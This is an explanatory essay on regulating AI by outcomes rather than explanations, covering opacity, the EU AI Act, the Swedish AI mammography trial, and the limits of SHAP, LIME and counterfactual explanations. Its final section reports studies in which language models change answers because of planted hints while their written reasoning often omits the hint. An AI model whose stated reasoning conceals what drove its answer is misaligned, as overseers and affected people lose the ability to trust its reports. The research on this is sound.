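# Regulating AI by Outcomes Rather Than Explanations, and Accountability under the EU AI Act

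## What is outcome-based regulation, and what does it replace?

Outcome-based regulation, often called performance-based regulation, sets the result that a firm must achieve or avoid and lets the firm choose the method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make a house's walls solid but let him decide how. Modern examples include limits on factory emissions and on the time it takes to evacuate a building. The approach is attractive for AI because many AI systems work in ways that no person can follow, but a regulator can still check their results. The main alternative is to require an explanation of how a system reached its output.

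Suppose a software firm trains a model to screen CVs, using several years of job applications and a record of who got each job, and sells it to employers. An employer with 400 applications for one post uses the model to rank them and reads the top 30. The applicant ranked 212th asks why she came below someone with less experience. The employer does not know, and neither do the software firm's engineers, although they can read every number in the model.

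This tool is hypothetical, but Amazon once built one much like it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, open with the case, in which Amazon tested its CV-screening algorithm and discovered that it systematically disadvantaged women. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), attribute the bias to historical training data in which male applicants heavily outnumbered women. Amazon abandoned the tool. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also uses hiring to show why the EU's AI law exists: if nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly.

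### Why the maker cannot say

A simple screening program might be a scorecard:

score = 2 × years of experience + 5 × relevant degree + 3 × second language

Anyone can recompute an applicant's total and see which line kept her from getting the place. One more year of experience adds two points to any applicant's total.

A learned model has no such lines. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit the past data. The form is often a neural network, made of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, puts the sum through a non-linear function (one whose graph is not a straight line) and passes the result to the next layer. Coglianese and Crum put the number of units in such networks at millions or billions. Because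 of the non-linear step, the effect of an extra year of experience depends on everything else in the CV, and the same year may raise one person's score and lower another's. No one can therefore give the applicant in 212th place a fixed value for each line. Nor can the engineers recall a reason for these relationships, because they did not choose them.

Some systems are opaque for other reasons, however. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished between opacity due to secrecy, to lack of expertise and to the complexity of machine learning itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is among the later works that build on her distinction, which matters in practice because each type of opacity needs its own remedy.

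When the obstacle is secrecy, the vendor knows or could find out which parts of a CV its tool rewards, but will not tell. Cofone and Strandburg call this deliberate opacity. Firms usually defend it by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will "game" the system. A clear case is COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Rost describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess, given access. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not have that access when it ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. It let judges keep using the program, but required written warnings about its limits and barred them from treating its score as the deciding factor. An order to disclose the method would have resolved the secrecy.

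Disclosing how a system works doesn't help people who lack the expertise to understand it. If a vendor gives its full code and parameters to an employer's personnel department, the department will understand the system no better, though a specialist might. The remedy is training or an independent auditor.

Complexity makes AI systems opaque to specialists as well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two forms of this opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow any single connection but there are too many to follow them all, or when its maker retrains it every few weeks and each review is out of date before it ends. It is opaque in principle when no human could be in a position to understand it, for instance because nobody can identify what its inner layers represent. They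 hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, and no disclosure removes that opacity.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes cases where only the people affected lack knowledge, cases where the experts lack it too, and cases where nobody, not even an expert, could have it. His question, "opaque to whom?", is useful to ask about the CV tool because the applicant, the employer and the vendor each lack different information.

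A vendor has an obvious motive to claim that its model is too complex to explain when it really wants to keep the model secret. Cofone and Strandburg advise against taking such claims at face value, for three reasons. The firm chose the type of model, and so chose how opaque it would be. A more explainable model often performs only slightly worse. And the firm can disclose plenty about even an inscrutable model, such as its objective and its training data. This is compatible with what Wood and Rebera say, since even if nobody can trace how the network produced the 212th place, the vendor can still hand over the training data and the ranks it gave to men and to women.

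### Four kinds of rule

A legislator who wants to prevent unfair screening can aim at several things. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter in a study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, sorts rules along two dimensions. The first is whether a rule requires or prohibits an action (a "means") or a result (an "end"). The second is whether it targets one contributor to a problem, which the National Academies call "micro", or the ultimate problem, which they call "macro".

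US car regulation uses both levels. The regulator issues hundreds of separate crash safety standards on lighting, braking, stability and so on, each aimed at one cause of death and injury. The same regulator also sets an average fuel economy that a carmaker's whole fleet must reach, but leaves decisions about weight, engines and aerodynamics to the carmaker.

The two dimensions give four types of rule. The right-hand column applies each to the CV tool.

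| Type of rule | Place in the scheme | Example from the National Academies | A rule for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design rule | Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | The tool may not use an applicant's name, sex, age or postcode |
| Outcome rule | Micro-ends | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels | Among equally qualified applicants, the shares of men and women on the shortlist may differ by at most five percentage points |
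| Management-based rule | Macro-means | Establish and execute a safety management programme | The vendor must analyse how the tool could treat applicants unfairly, write a plan to prevent it, and test and revise the plan every year |
| General duty or liability | Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Vendor and employer must not discriminate against applicants, and must compensate those they harm |

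The design rule is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector only has to read the list of inputs, but it is also the furthest from the harm. Coglianese and Crum explain that banning racial variables does not end racial discrimination, because the model can learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes. In a CV, a career break or membership of a netball club could also stand in for sex. Coglianese and Crum add that such blunt rules can backfire if they stop developers from finding out that their models discriminate. Design rules can also set requirements instead of bans. In their example, the EU's AI Act regulates the statistical properties of the data that developers may use to train certain systems.

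The outcome rule in the table closes the loophole, because the tool fails the test whichever input caused the gap. The vendor may choose how to fix it, for example by dropping a variable, rebalancing its training data or replacing the network with a scorecard. But as Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead point out, such rules depend on an agency's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance, and reliable information can be hard or impossible to get.

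The rule can be written loosely or tightly. Their example is the vegetation beside a railway line. A loose rule forbids it to become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while a tight one requires it to be at least three feet from the track. For the CV tool, "must not unfairly disadvantage women" is loose and leaves much to the judgment of the regulator and the firm. The five-point margin is tight, so the vendor knows exactly whether it complies, but it can also manipulate the number.

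Management-based rules suit problems whose outcomes are hard to measure directly. The National Academies note that these rules also need regulators with enough expertise to judge each firm's plan, and whether the planning makes products safer is an empirical question. Coglianese and Crum still want AI regulation to rely mainly on this type of rule. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed requirements, whether for performance or design. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as AI-assisted braking in cars, which can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes.

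That exception matters a great deal for outcome-based regulation. Ranking CVs for a given post is a fairly narrow task, so a rule can set a standard for the result, although people agree less about what a good ranking is than about what it means to stop in time. A general chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and gives advice has no single result to test.

General duties and liability target harm directly and mostly take effect after it occurs. The National Academies observe that firms may underestimate what they will owe or count on bankruptcy to limit it.

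The National Academies acknowledge that the terms in this field are inconsistent. Their list of common terms groups "outcome-based regulation" with general duties and liability, and puts "performance-based regulation" in two different categories. In the plain sense, which is the most useful for AI, an outcome rule names a result that a system must achieve or avoid, and a regulator can test for that result before anyone sues. Liability also depends on results, but it works through claims for compensation, so it is clearer to keep calling it liability.

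In this classification, outcome-based regulation is an alternative to design rules and to compulsory explanation, which is itself a rule about means. The vendor must explain the ranking, in the hope that the explanation will expose or deter unfair treatment. The National Academies likewise treat disclosure duties as a means of informing consumers or making firms more aware of the problems they cause. Outcome-based regulation replaces less than its advocates sometimes suggest, because management duties and liability can apply alongside an outcome rule, and regulators of high-hazard industries do combine these types.

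### Four things called transparency

Calls for explanation are often framed as calls for "transparency", a word that covers several duties, some much harder than others. The easiest is giving applicants notice that software will rank them, which takes one sentence in a job advertisement. The next easiest is documenting how the vendor built the tool, including the data, the tests and the known weaknesses. Developers have standard formats for this, called model cards (for models) and datasheets (for datasets).

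It is harder to explain the model in general, which means saying which features of a CV tend to raise or lower an applicant's rank. Explaining one decision is the hardest, and that is the explanation the applicant in 212th place wants.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe two common techniques for explaining single decisions. A counterfactual explanation presents a similar case that would have come out differently. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. The other technique, SHAP, gives each input a number for how much it mattered to the output. For the CV tool, a counterfactual might read "with two more years of experience you would have made the shortlist", while SHAP might show a large negative number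 beside a career break. Both are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. They give a simplified account of the model's behaviour rather than a reading of its own workings, and how far to trust them is a separate question.

Compliance schemes do not always separate these duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into technical checks, has one heading each for explainability, the traceability of models and data, and disclosing the use of AI. A single heading for explainability can hide a gap, because a vendor may know that experience counts most overall but not know how the system assessed a particular applicant.

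A model's complexity hinders both kinds of explanation but does not affect notice or documentation. Someone asked for reasons can therefore reply that the model is a black box, but that reply does not answer a request for test results. Supporters of outcome rules also need documentation, since a regulator cannot check shortlisting rates that nobody recorded, but they do not need an explanation of why one applicant came 212th.

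### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and combines several of these types of rule. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission, it bans nine practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces. The Act's main duties apply to the next level, high-risk systems, which are followed by systems of limited risk and of minimal or no risk. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III or is a safety component of certain regulated products under Annex I. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act also divides responsibility between two main roles, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while the deployer uses it in its own work. For the CV tool, the software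 firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A company that builds a screening tool for its own recruitment, as Amazon did, would be both provider and deployer.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore still be using a CV tool in 2031 that the vendor first sold in November 2027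 and that has never had to meet the high-risk duties.

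## Why judge an AI system by its results rather than its reasons?

The case for outcome rules rests on a short argument:

1. People want explanations for the sake of other ends, such as safety, fair treatment and the chance to put a mistake right.
2. Regulators can define those ends and measure them directly.
3. Requiring an explanation can make a system less accurate.
4. Regulators should therefore set the ends, check the results and leave the method to the firm.

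The point about accuracy applies only to tasks where readable models do worse, and Cofone and Strandburg say the gap is often small. It is harder to say whether a regulator can define and measure everything people want from an explanation.

### Explanations as tools

David Weinberger, a writer and researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made an early version of the argument in two essays of 28 January 2018, *Don't make AI artificially stupid in the name of transparency* in Wired and *Optimization over Explanation* for the Center. Quartz reported on the second essay and quoted his reasoning that people who build a model by hand cut the variables down to a set small enough to understand. He argued that a learned model can predict well without that reduction, and that simplifying it until people can follow it throws away the complexity that made it useful.

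Weinberger proposes that society instead decide what a system optimises. For a self-driving car, that means deciding whether to favour speed or safety, and whether to save one life if two others die as a result. Legislators can settle such questions without knowing anything about neural networks, and manufacturers can then design cars accordingly. Setting a speed limit involves a similar choice. A lower limit saves lives but makes journeys longer, and legislators can weigh these effects without knowing how an engine works.

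Weinberger also expects machines to keep making mistakes, so he would look for trends across many decisions rather than analyze each error. On this view, a pattern across ten thousand applications is much stronger evidence about the CV tool than one odd ranking.

In a later essay, *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) writes that "explanations are tools" and need only be accurate enough for the task that prompted them. He still supports research into making models interpretable and calls interpretability a powerful weapon against bias. But he points out that developers can also detect some biases by changing an input and watching the output, even if they don't know where the bias came from. For the CV tool, a tester could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. He adds that developers can adjust a model's training settings until its results become fairer, without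 necessarily knowing why the adjustment worked.

Weinberger's proposal has a gap, because a system can optimise exactly what its makers chose and still do harm. For instance, a CV-screening tool built to match a biased employer's past choices becomes more unfair the better it predicts those choices. A regulator who approves a system's goal must therefore also test its results.

### The argument from medicine

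The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that people already trust results over reasons in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) draws on the same argument and adds the example of paracetamol, which researchers still do not fully understand. Patients take these drugs because trials and long experience show that they help.

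Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the forces on it almost completely. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, and treatments based on a convincing theory can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

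For AI, the argument leads to a rule much like a drug licence. A hospital may use a system only for tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate. The testers should compare it with the care patients would otherwise get, and repeat the tests as patients and practices change. Under such a rule, a more accurate opaque model is preferable to a less accurate readable one, because missed diagnoses harm patients.

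Judging an AI system by its results means trusting the tester rather than the model. Babic and colleagues observe that patients would not trust a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration if they believed the agency had no interest in their safety. If the vendor of a CV-screening tool runs its own tests and publishes only the favorable results, an employer has no comparable reason to trust the tool.

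Treating people also differs from choosing among them. A painkiller that works for one patient does not deprive another, and both patients agree with the doctor about what success means. Job applicants compete for a single post and may reasonably disagree with the employer about what should count.

### An opaque system on trial

Breast screening is an unusually good test case for judging AI by its results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first sorted the images by risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with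 the AI marking suspicious areas. The developers had trained and tested the system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. That let them calculate sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

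sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | Not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18 |
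| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Significant (p = 0.031) |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference (p = 0.88) |

The interval cancer rate, the trial's main measure, was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could easily account for the difference. The data therefore do not support ecancer's presentation of it as a reduction that AI achieved. Gommers and colleagues did establish "non-inferiority", because the upper end of the interval fell just inside the margin they had set in advance, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher. They also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), but they offer this comparison only as a description.

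The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it should be interpreted with care. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the extra tumours may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced much later or never caused harm, and finding those raises measured sensitivity as much as finding dangerous ones. Neither measure counts deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent.

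Even so, this is far better evidence than most AI systems have, and none of it depended on an account of how the model worked. The AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the trial's interim results. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI with radiologists rather than AI alone. It covered only one country and one type of scanner, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the system works equally well for every group. The product tested was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026), and an updated version would need its own evidence.

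Screening also suits this method because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and everyone agrees that missing it was bad. But an employer who rejects an applicant never learns how well she would have done the job. The CV tool's vendor can measure how many women reach the shortlist, but will struggle to measure how many good candidates the tool rejected.

### Validation as the central requirement

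Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, turn the argument into a proposal for regulators. They want validation, which means testing whether a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, to become a central pillar of AI regulation. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether people can understand them. Here are the four combinations, with a version of the CV tool for each:

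| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Reliable and readable, but often limited to simpler models or low-stakes uses. *A scorecard that tests show to predict job performance.* | Reliable but unreadable, like many deep-learning systems. Calls for liability rules and incentives to be more transparent. *A neural network that passes the same tests.* |
| **Not valid, or not yet** | Readable but provisional. Suits a regulatory sandbox, where firms test a system under supervision and lighter rules. *A new scorecard that nobody has tested.* | Unreliable and unreadable. Calls for audits and stress tests before release, and sometimes a ban. *A network trained on biased hiring records and never tested.* |

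The lower left cell shows that a readable system can be unsafe. A scorecard that awards five points for a degree is easy to understand, whether or not people with degrees do the job better. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel worry that people may trust such a system without good reason.

They would require independent bodies to validate AI systems both before and after release, with publicly funded datasets and computing power so that smaller firms can afford it. The tests would cover fairness and legal compliance as well as technical performance. Firms would also have to document their data, methods and known limitations, and keep human oversight for sensitive uses. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even without fault, would give firms another reason to test thoroughly.

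Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would still make developers invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, and they warn that the emphasis on validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity". They also concede that opacity makes it hard to find the source of an error or bias. If a credit-scoring system penalises one group because of flawed data, the people it harms may be unable to identify the cause or challenge it.

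What counts as "reasonable" matters a great deal in that warning, because vendors choose how opaque their models are. The condition would work better if regulators judged the cost before vendors made that choice. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing, which is a large gap in a scheme that depends on validity.

### What people need reasons for

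The applicant in 212th place gains little from learning that the tool shortlists men and women at similar rates. She wants to know whether to take a course, look for a different kind of job or complain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation in 2022, and the objection associated with her work is that people need reasons to contest decisions and plan their lives. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a similar argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfaro. They argue that people make plans that stretch over years, and that an opaque bureaucracy exposes them to setbacks they can neither foresee nor reverse, since one refusal can upset much else in a person's life.

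A defender of outcome rules could rightly reply that the ability to plan is another end a regulator can measure, for instance by following rejected applicants and checking whether those who acted on the tool's advice did better the next time. But the firm would still have to give them that advice. Explanation is still a tool, as Weinberger holds, but it has no obvious substitute for this purpose.

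Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current explanation methods often cannot guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support a judgment of blame. Pamuk raises a different problem, which would remain even if every explanation were correct. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents what they must change to get their child back, such as stopping drinking or moving house. The parents have a way to reverse the decision, but little choice except to obey a system they cannot question. Many different changes might have reversed the decision, and whoever designs the explanation method decides which one the parents hear about. The advice also presents the parents as the problem and leaves the system's standards unquestioned.

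Other objections concern power. Pamuk cites Seth Lazar and Jocelyn Maclure for the view that AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. In March 2025, for example, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Pamuk writes that the government gave the students no evidence or grounds and did not explain how it was using the AI. A low error rate would not answer the students' complaint, because the public could not tell what the government counted as support for terrorist groups, let alone object to it.

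This argument applies most strongly to governments, because people cannot go elsewhere. A private employer has less power over any one applicant, but if many employers buy the same tool, it could shut that applicant out of much of the job market.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan raise the related point that accurate prediction does not make a decision legitimate. A CV tool might predict very accurately which applicants will stay for five years, partly by marking down people who seem likely to have children. More accuracy would not make it any less objectionable. A regulator could forbid that result too, but only after someone had thought of it. Someone must still decide which results to forbid, and measurement cannot settle that decision.

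### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

The best reply to these objections uses a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with John, who gives blood because he suspects that he has a contagious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

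They hold that an explanation of an AI decision should supply the first kind of reason and usually fails to, whereas a justification needs only the second. Appeal courts already work roughly this way. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, and does not try to discover what the trial judge was really thinking.

An employer could defend the CV tool in the same way, by stating that the ranking aims to predict first-year performance, that the tool uses only job-relevant information, and that independent tests found it accurate for both men and women. Each claim is open to challenge, and none describes what happens inside the network. Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to automated decisions, including hiring decisions, need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation.

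Pamuk reaches a similar position by way of democratic theory, and separates five things that an institution might have to justify:

- why this person received this decision
- why the decision rule is sound
- why the system optimises the measure it does
- how, and how well, its developers trained it to do so
- how it affects society, including who gains and who loses

Explanation methods mostly address the first two. Pamuk would focus on the other three, because they involve human choices that ordinary citizens can judge. Some scholars, including London, would drop the demand that a model's patterns make intuitive sense. Pamuk accepts that they may never make sense, but wants officials to make the system intelligible by defending its purpose and effects. A tool like Amazon's would have failed at this stage, because "We trained it to imitate our past hiring" is a poor reason for optimising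 that measure, and people can see that without inspecting the model.

Pamuk differs from Babic and colleagues on who decides whether a justification is good enough. Babic and colleagues require it to be ethically acceptable, which leaves room for several moral theories. Pamuk wants citizens to set and contest the standards through politics, and officials to be accountable for meeting them.

Justification also has limits, and some of them appear in Babic and colleagues' own examples. They imagine a simple, readable program that ranks patients for organ transplants by legitimate criteria, except that it also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. But understanding is still useful here, because anyone who reads the program will find the rule about cars, while someone who tests only its results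 will find it only if they think to compare patients by car. They also concede that an appeal court would care about a trial judge's real motive if there were evidence of a bribe. Likewise, if the CV tool really ranks people by sex, a respectable argument for the same ranking should not make it acceptable.

Results can still reveal a lot about a hidden process. In another of their examples, an algorithm ranks 50 white and 50 Black patients for kidneys and puts every white patient first, although the Black patients are younger and healthier. Babic and colleagues consider whether a random process could justify even this queue. A fair draw would produce that split about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts, so anyone who saw the queue could safely rule out chance. Real disparities are rarely so stark, and smaller ones take far more data to detect.

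The applicant ranked 212th may still have a complaint that a defence of the whole system cannot answer. The tool could be accurate on average and fair between men and women, and still have misread her seven years of experience as one year. To find that error, she needs to see the information the tool used about her, which the employer can supply without explaining the model. If that information is correct and she still wants to know why she ranked so low, only an accurate explanation of her own case will help.

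## How far can explanations of an AI system be trusted?

The applicant in 212th place needs a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually drove her ranking. An explanation can also be merely plausible, meaning it sounds right whether or not the model works that way. The two are hard to tell apart because nobody has a list of the factors that actually drove the model's output to check the explanation against. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests, such as planting a known influence and checking whether it appears in the explanation.

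### How the explanations are made

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. SHAP, the most widely used method, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out a team's gains among its members. Suppose that the CV tool considers only experience and career breaks. A typical applicant has three years of experience and no break, and scores 50. The applicant in 212th place has seven years and a break, and scores 46. To account for the four points between them, the software runs the model on every combination:

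| Years of experience | Career break | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (typical) | No (typical) | 50 |
| 7 (hers) | No (typical) | 62 |
| 3 (typical) | Yes (hers) | 40 |
| 7 (hers) | Yes (hers) | 46 |

The effect of each input depends on which one the software changes first. If it starts with experience, her seven years add 12 points and the break then costs 16. If it starts with the break, the break costs only 10 points and her experience then adds 6. SHAP takes the average:

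experience = (12 + 6) ÷ 2 = +9

career break = (−16 − 10) ÷ 2 = −13

These add up to −4, exactly the gap between the two scores. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so software relies on shortcuts and samples.

The table shows that she would have scored 62 without her career break, a gain of 16. The −13 is therefore not the number of points the break took off her score, although it is easy to read it that way. Both figures would also change if the vendor compared her with shortlisted applicants instead of a typical applicant.

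LIME, another common attribution method, makes many altered copies of her CV and records the score the model gives each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving the most importance to the copies closest to her real CV. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

Software finds a counterfactual explanation by altering the applicant's CV, rerunning the model and reporting the smallest change that would have put her on the shortlist, such as two more years of experience. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running the altered CV, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such an explanation may help to satisfy a legal duty to explain. But, as with the parents in Pamuk's example, the method's designer decides which of several possible changes she hears about, here by choosing how to weigh a year of work against a second language. Making the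 reported change also may not get her shortlisted next time, because she will face different competitors and the model may have been retrained.

If the CV tool runs on a large language model, it can also produce a written explanation for its scores. Such a model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. When the model writes out its reasoning before giving a score (a practice called chain of thought), that reasoning becomes part of the input to the score and can affect it. But much of the network's computation at each step never appears in the text, so the model might write "limited leadership experience" when a woman's name was what lowered the score.

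### A second model's reasons

Babic and Cohen's main criticism is that explainable AI is a "bait and switch", because people ask for a model's reasons and get a description of a different model built to imitate it. In LIME, the imitation is the weighted sum. It cannot match the network on every CV, because the two would then be equivalent and the vendor could use the weighted sum instead. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and "fool's gold", since the weighted sum gives a reason that fits the result, but the network may have reached that result in another way.

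LIME's explanations are also not unique. Whoever runs LIME must decide how simple the sum should be, how close a copy must be to count, and how to measure the error, and none of these choices has a single mathematically correct answer. Two careful analysts could therefore give the applicant different reasons for the same rank.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a general version of the point about imitation. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. By definition, no shorter program can match the model on every input, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs. Rao concludes that regulators face a trilemma, because no set of rules can allow unlimited capabilities and also demand explanations that people can understand and that have negligible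 error.

The theorem implies that a short explanation must fail somewhere, but not that it must fail for the applicant. Rao also shows that an explanation of a small region can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate there. A regulator can't use the theorem to measure how wrong a given explanation is, because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A network with a billion parameters may also do something fairly simple.

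Babic and Cohen say that their criticism extends beyond LIME, but it fits LIME best. SHAP and counterfactual methods can run the original model directly, so their results can accurately describe its outputs. They still do not show how the network got from the CV to the score, though an applicant who is told "career break: −13" will probably think that they do. Babic and Cohen would rather use models simple enough to read, even when those models are less accurate.

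### When attribution methods fail their tests

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc attribution methods on four real-world datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed about the same prediction, which suggests that they don't all recover the model's real reasons. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work. They had no principled way to decide which method to believe, and a vendor in that position can pick the explanation that looks best.

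Agreement between explanation methods would not be enough, however, since several methods can share a flaw. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the values that an image-recognition network had learned with random ones. Some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts of each picture, so their explanations evidently depended more on the picture than on the model.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that attribution, and several newer techniques for studying a network's interior, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. They compare this to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using standard analyses, found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions. They recommend that researchers treat an explanation as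 a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against explicit alternatives.

Some explanation methods also have mathematical limits that better software won't remove. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at common questions, such as which change would improve a person's result. The proof shows that this can happen, not that it happens with every model. The worked example above shows a mild case, in which removing the career break gains 16 points, not 13. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once someone has stated the question precisely, running the model many times on altered inputs can give a better answer.

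Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, have since proved a limit on ranking inputs by their overall importance to a model. They list three things that people want from such a ranking:

- it is faithful, so it matches the model
- it is stable, so it survives retraining
- it is complete, so it puts every input in order

No ranking of a model's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if some of the inputs are closely correlated. For example, years of experience and seniority of the last job title tend to rise together. A model can predict equally well from either, so training sometimes produces a model that relies more on experience and sometimes one that relies more on the title. A faithful ranking would differ between these two models, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of them. Ranking the two inputs as tied would avoid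 this conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%, and they think the true share is higher. Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. A lender who had to state the main reason for a refusal would in effect be choosing between the two at random.

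Averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models brings these reversals below 1%, though it also produces ties. This is useful for auditing a type of model. It is less useful to the applicant, because only one of those models ranked her, and the average may not describe the one that did.

Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the right values for each individual model. However, those values do not establish a lasting fact about which inputs matter. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses SHAP to check whether a tool discriminates through a proxy such as postcode, because the result can depend on the random numbers that training started from. An auditor who compares the tool's shortlisting rates for different groups does not face this particular problem.

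### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

In the standard test, researchers ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" (wording from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025). They count only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint has then almost certainly had an effect. They then measure how often that effect is disclosed in the written reasoning.

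In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%), followed by hints that flattered the user's opinion (53.9%).

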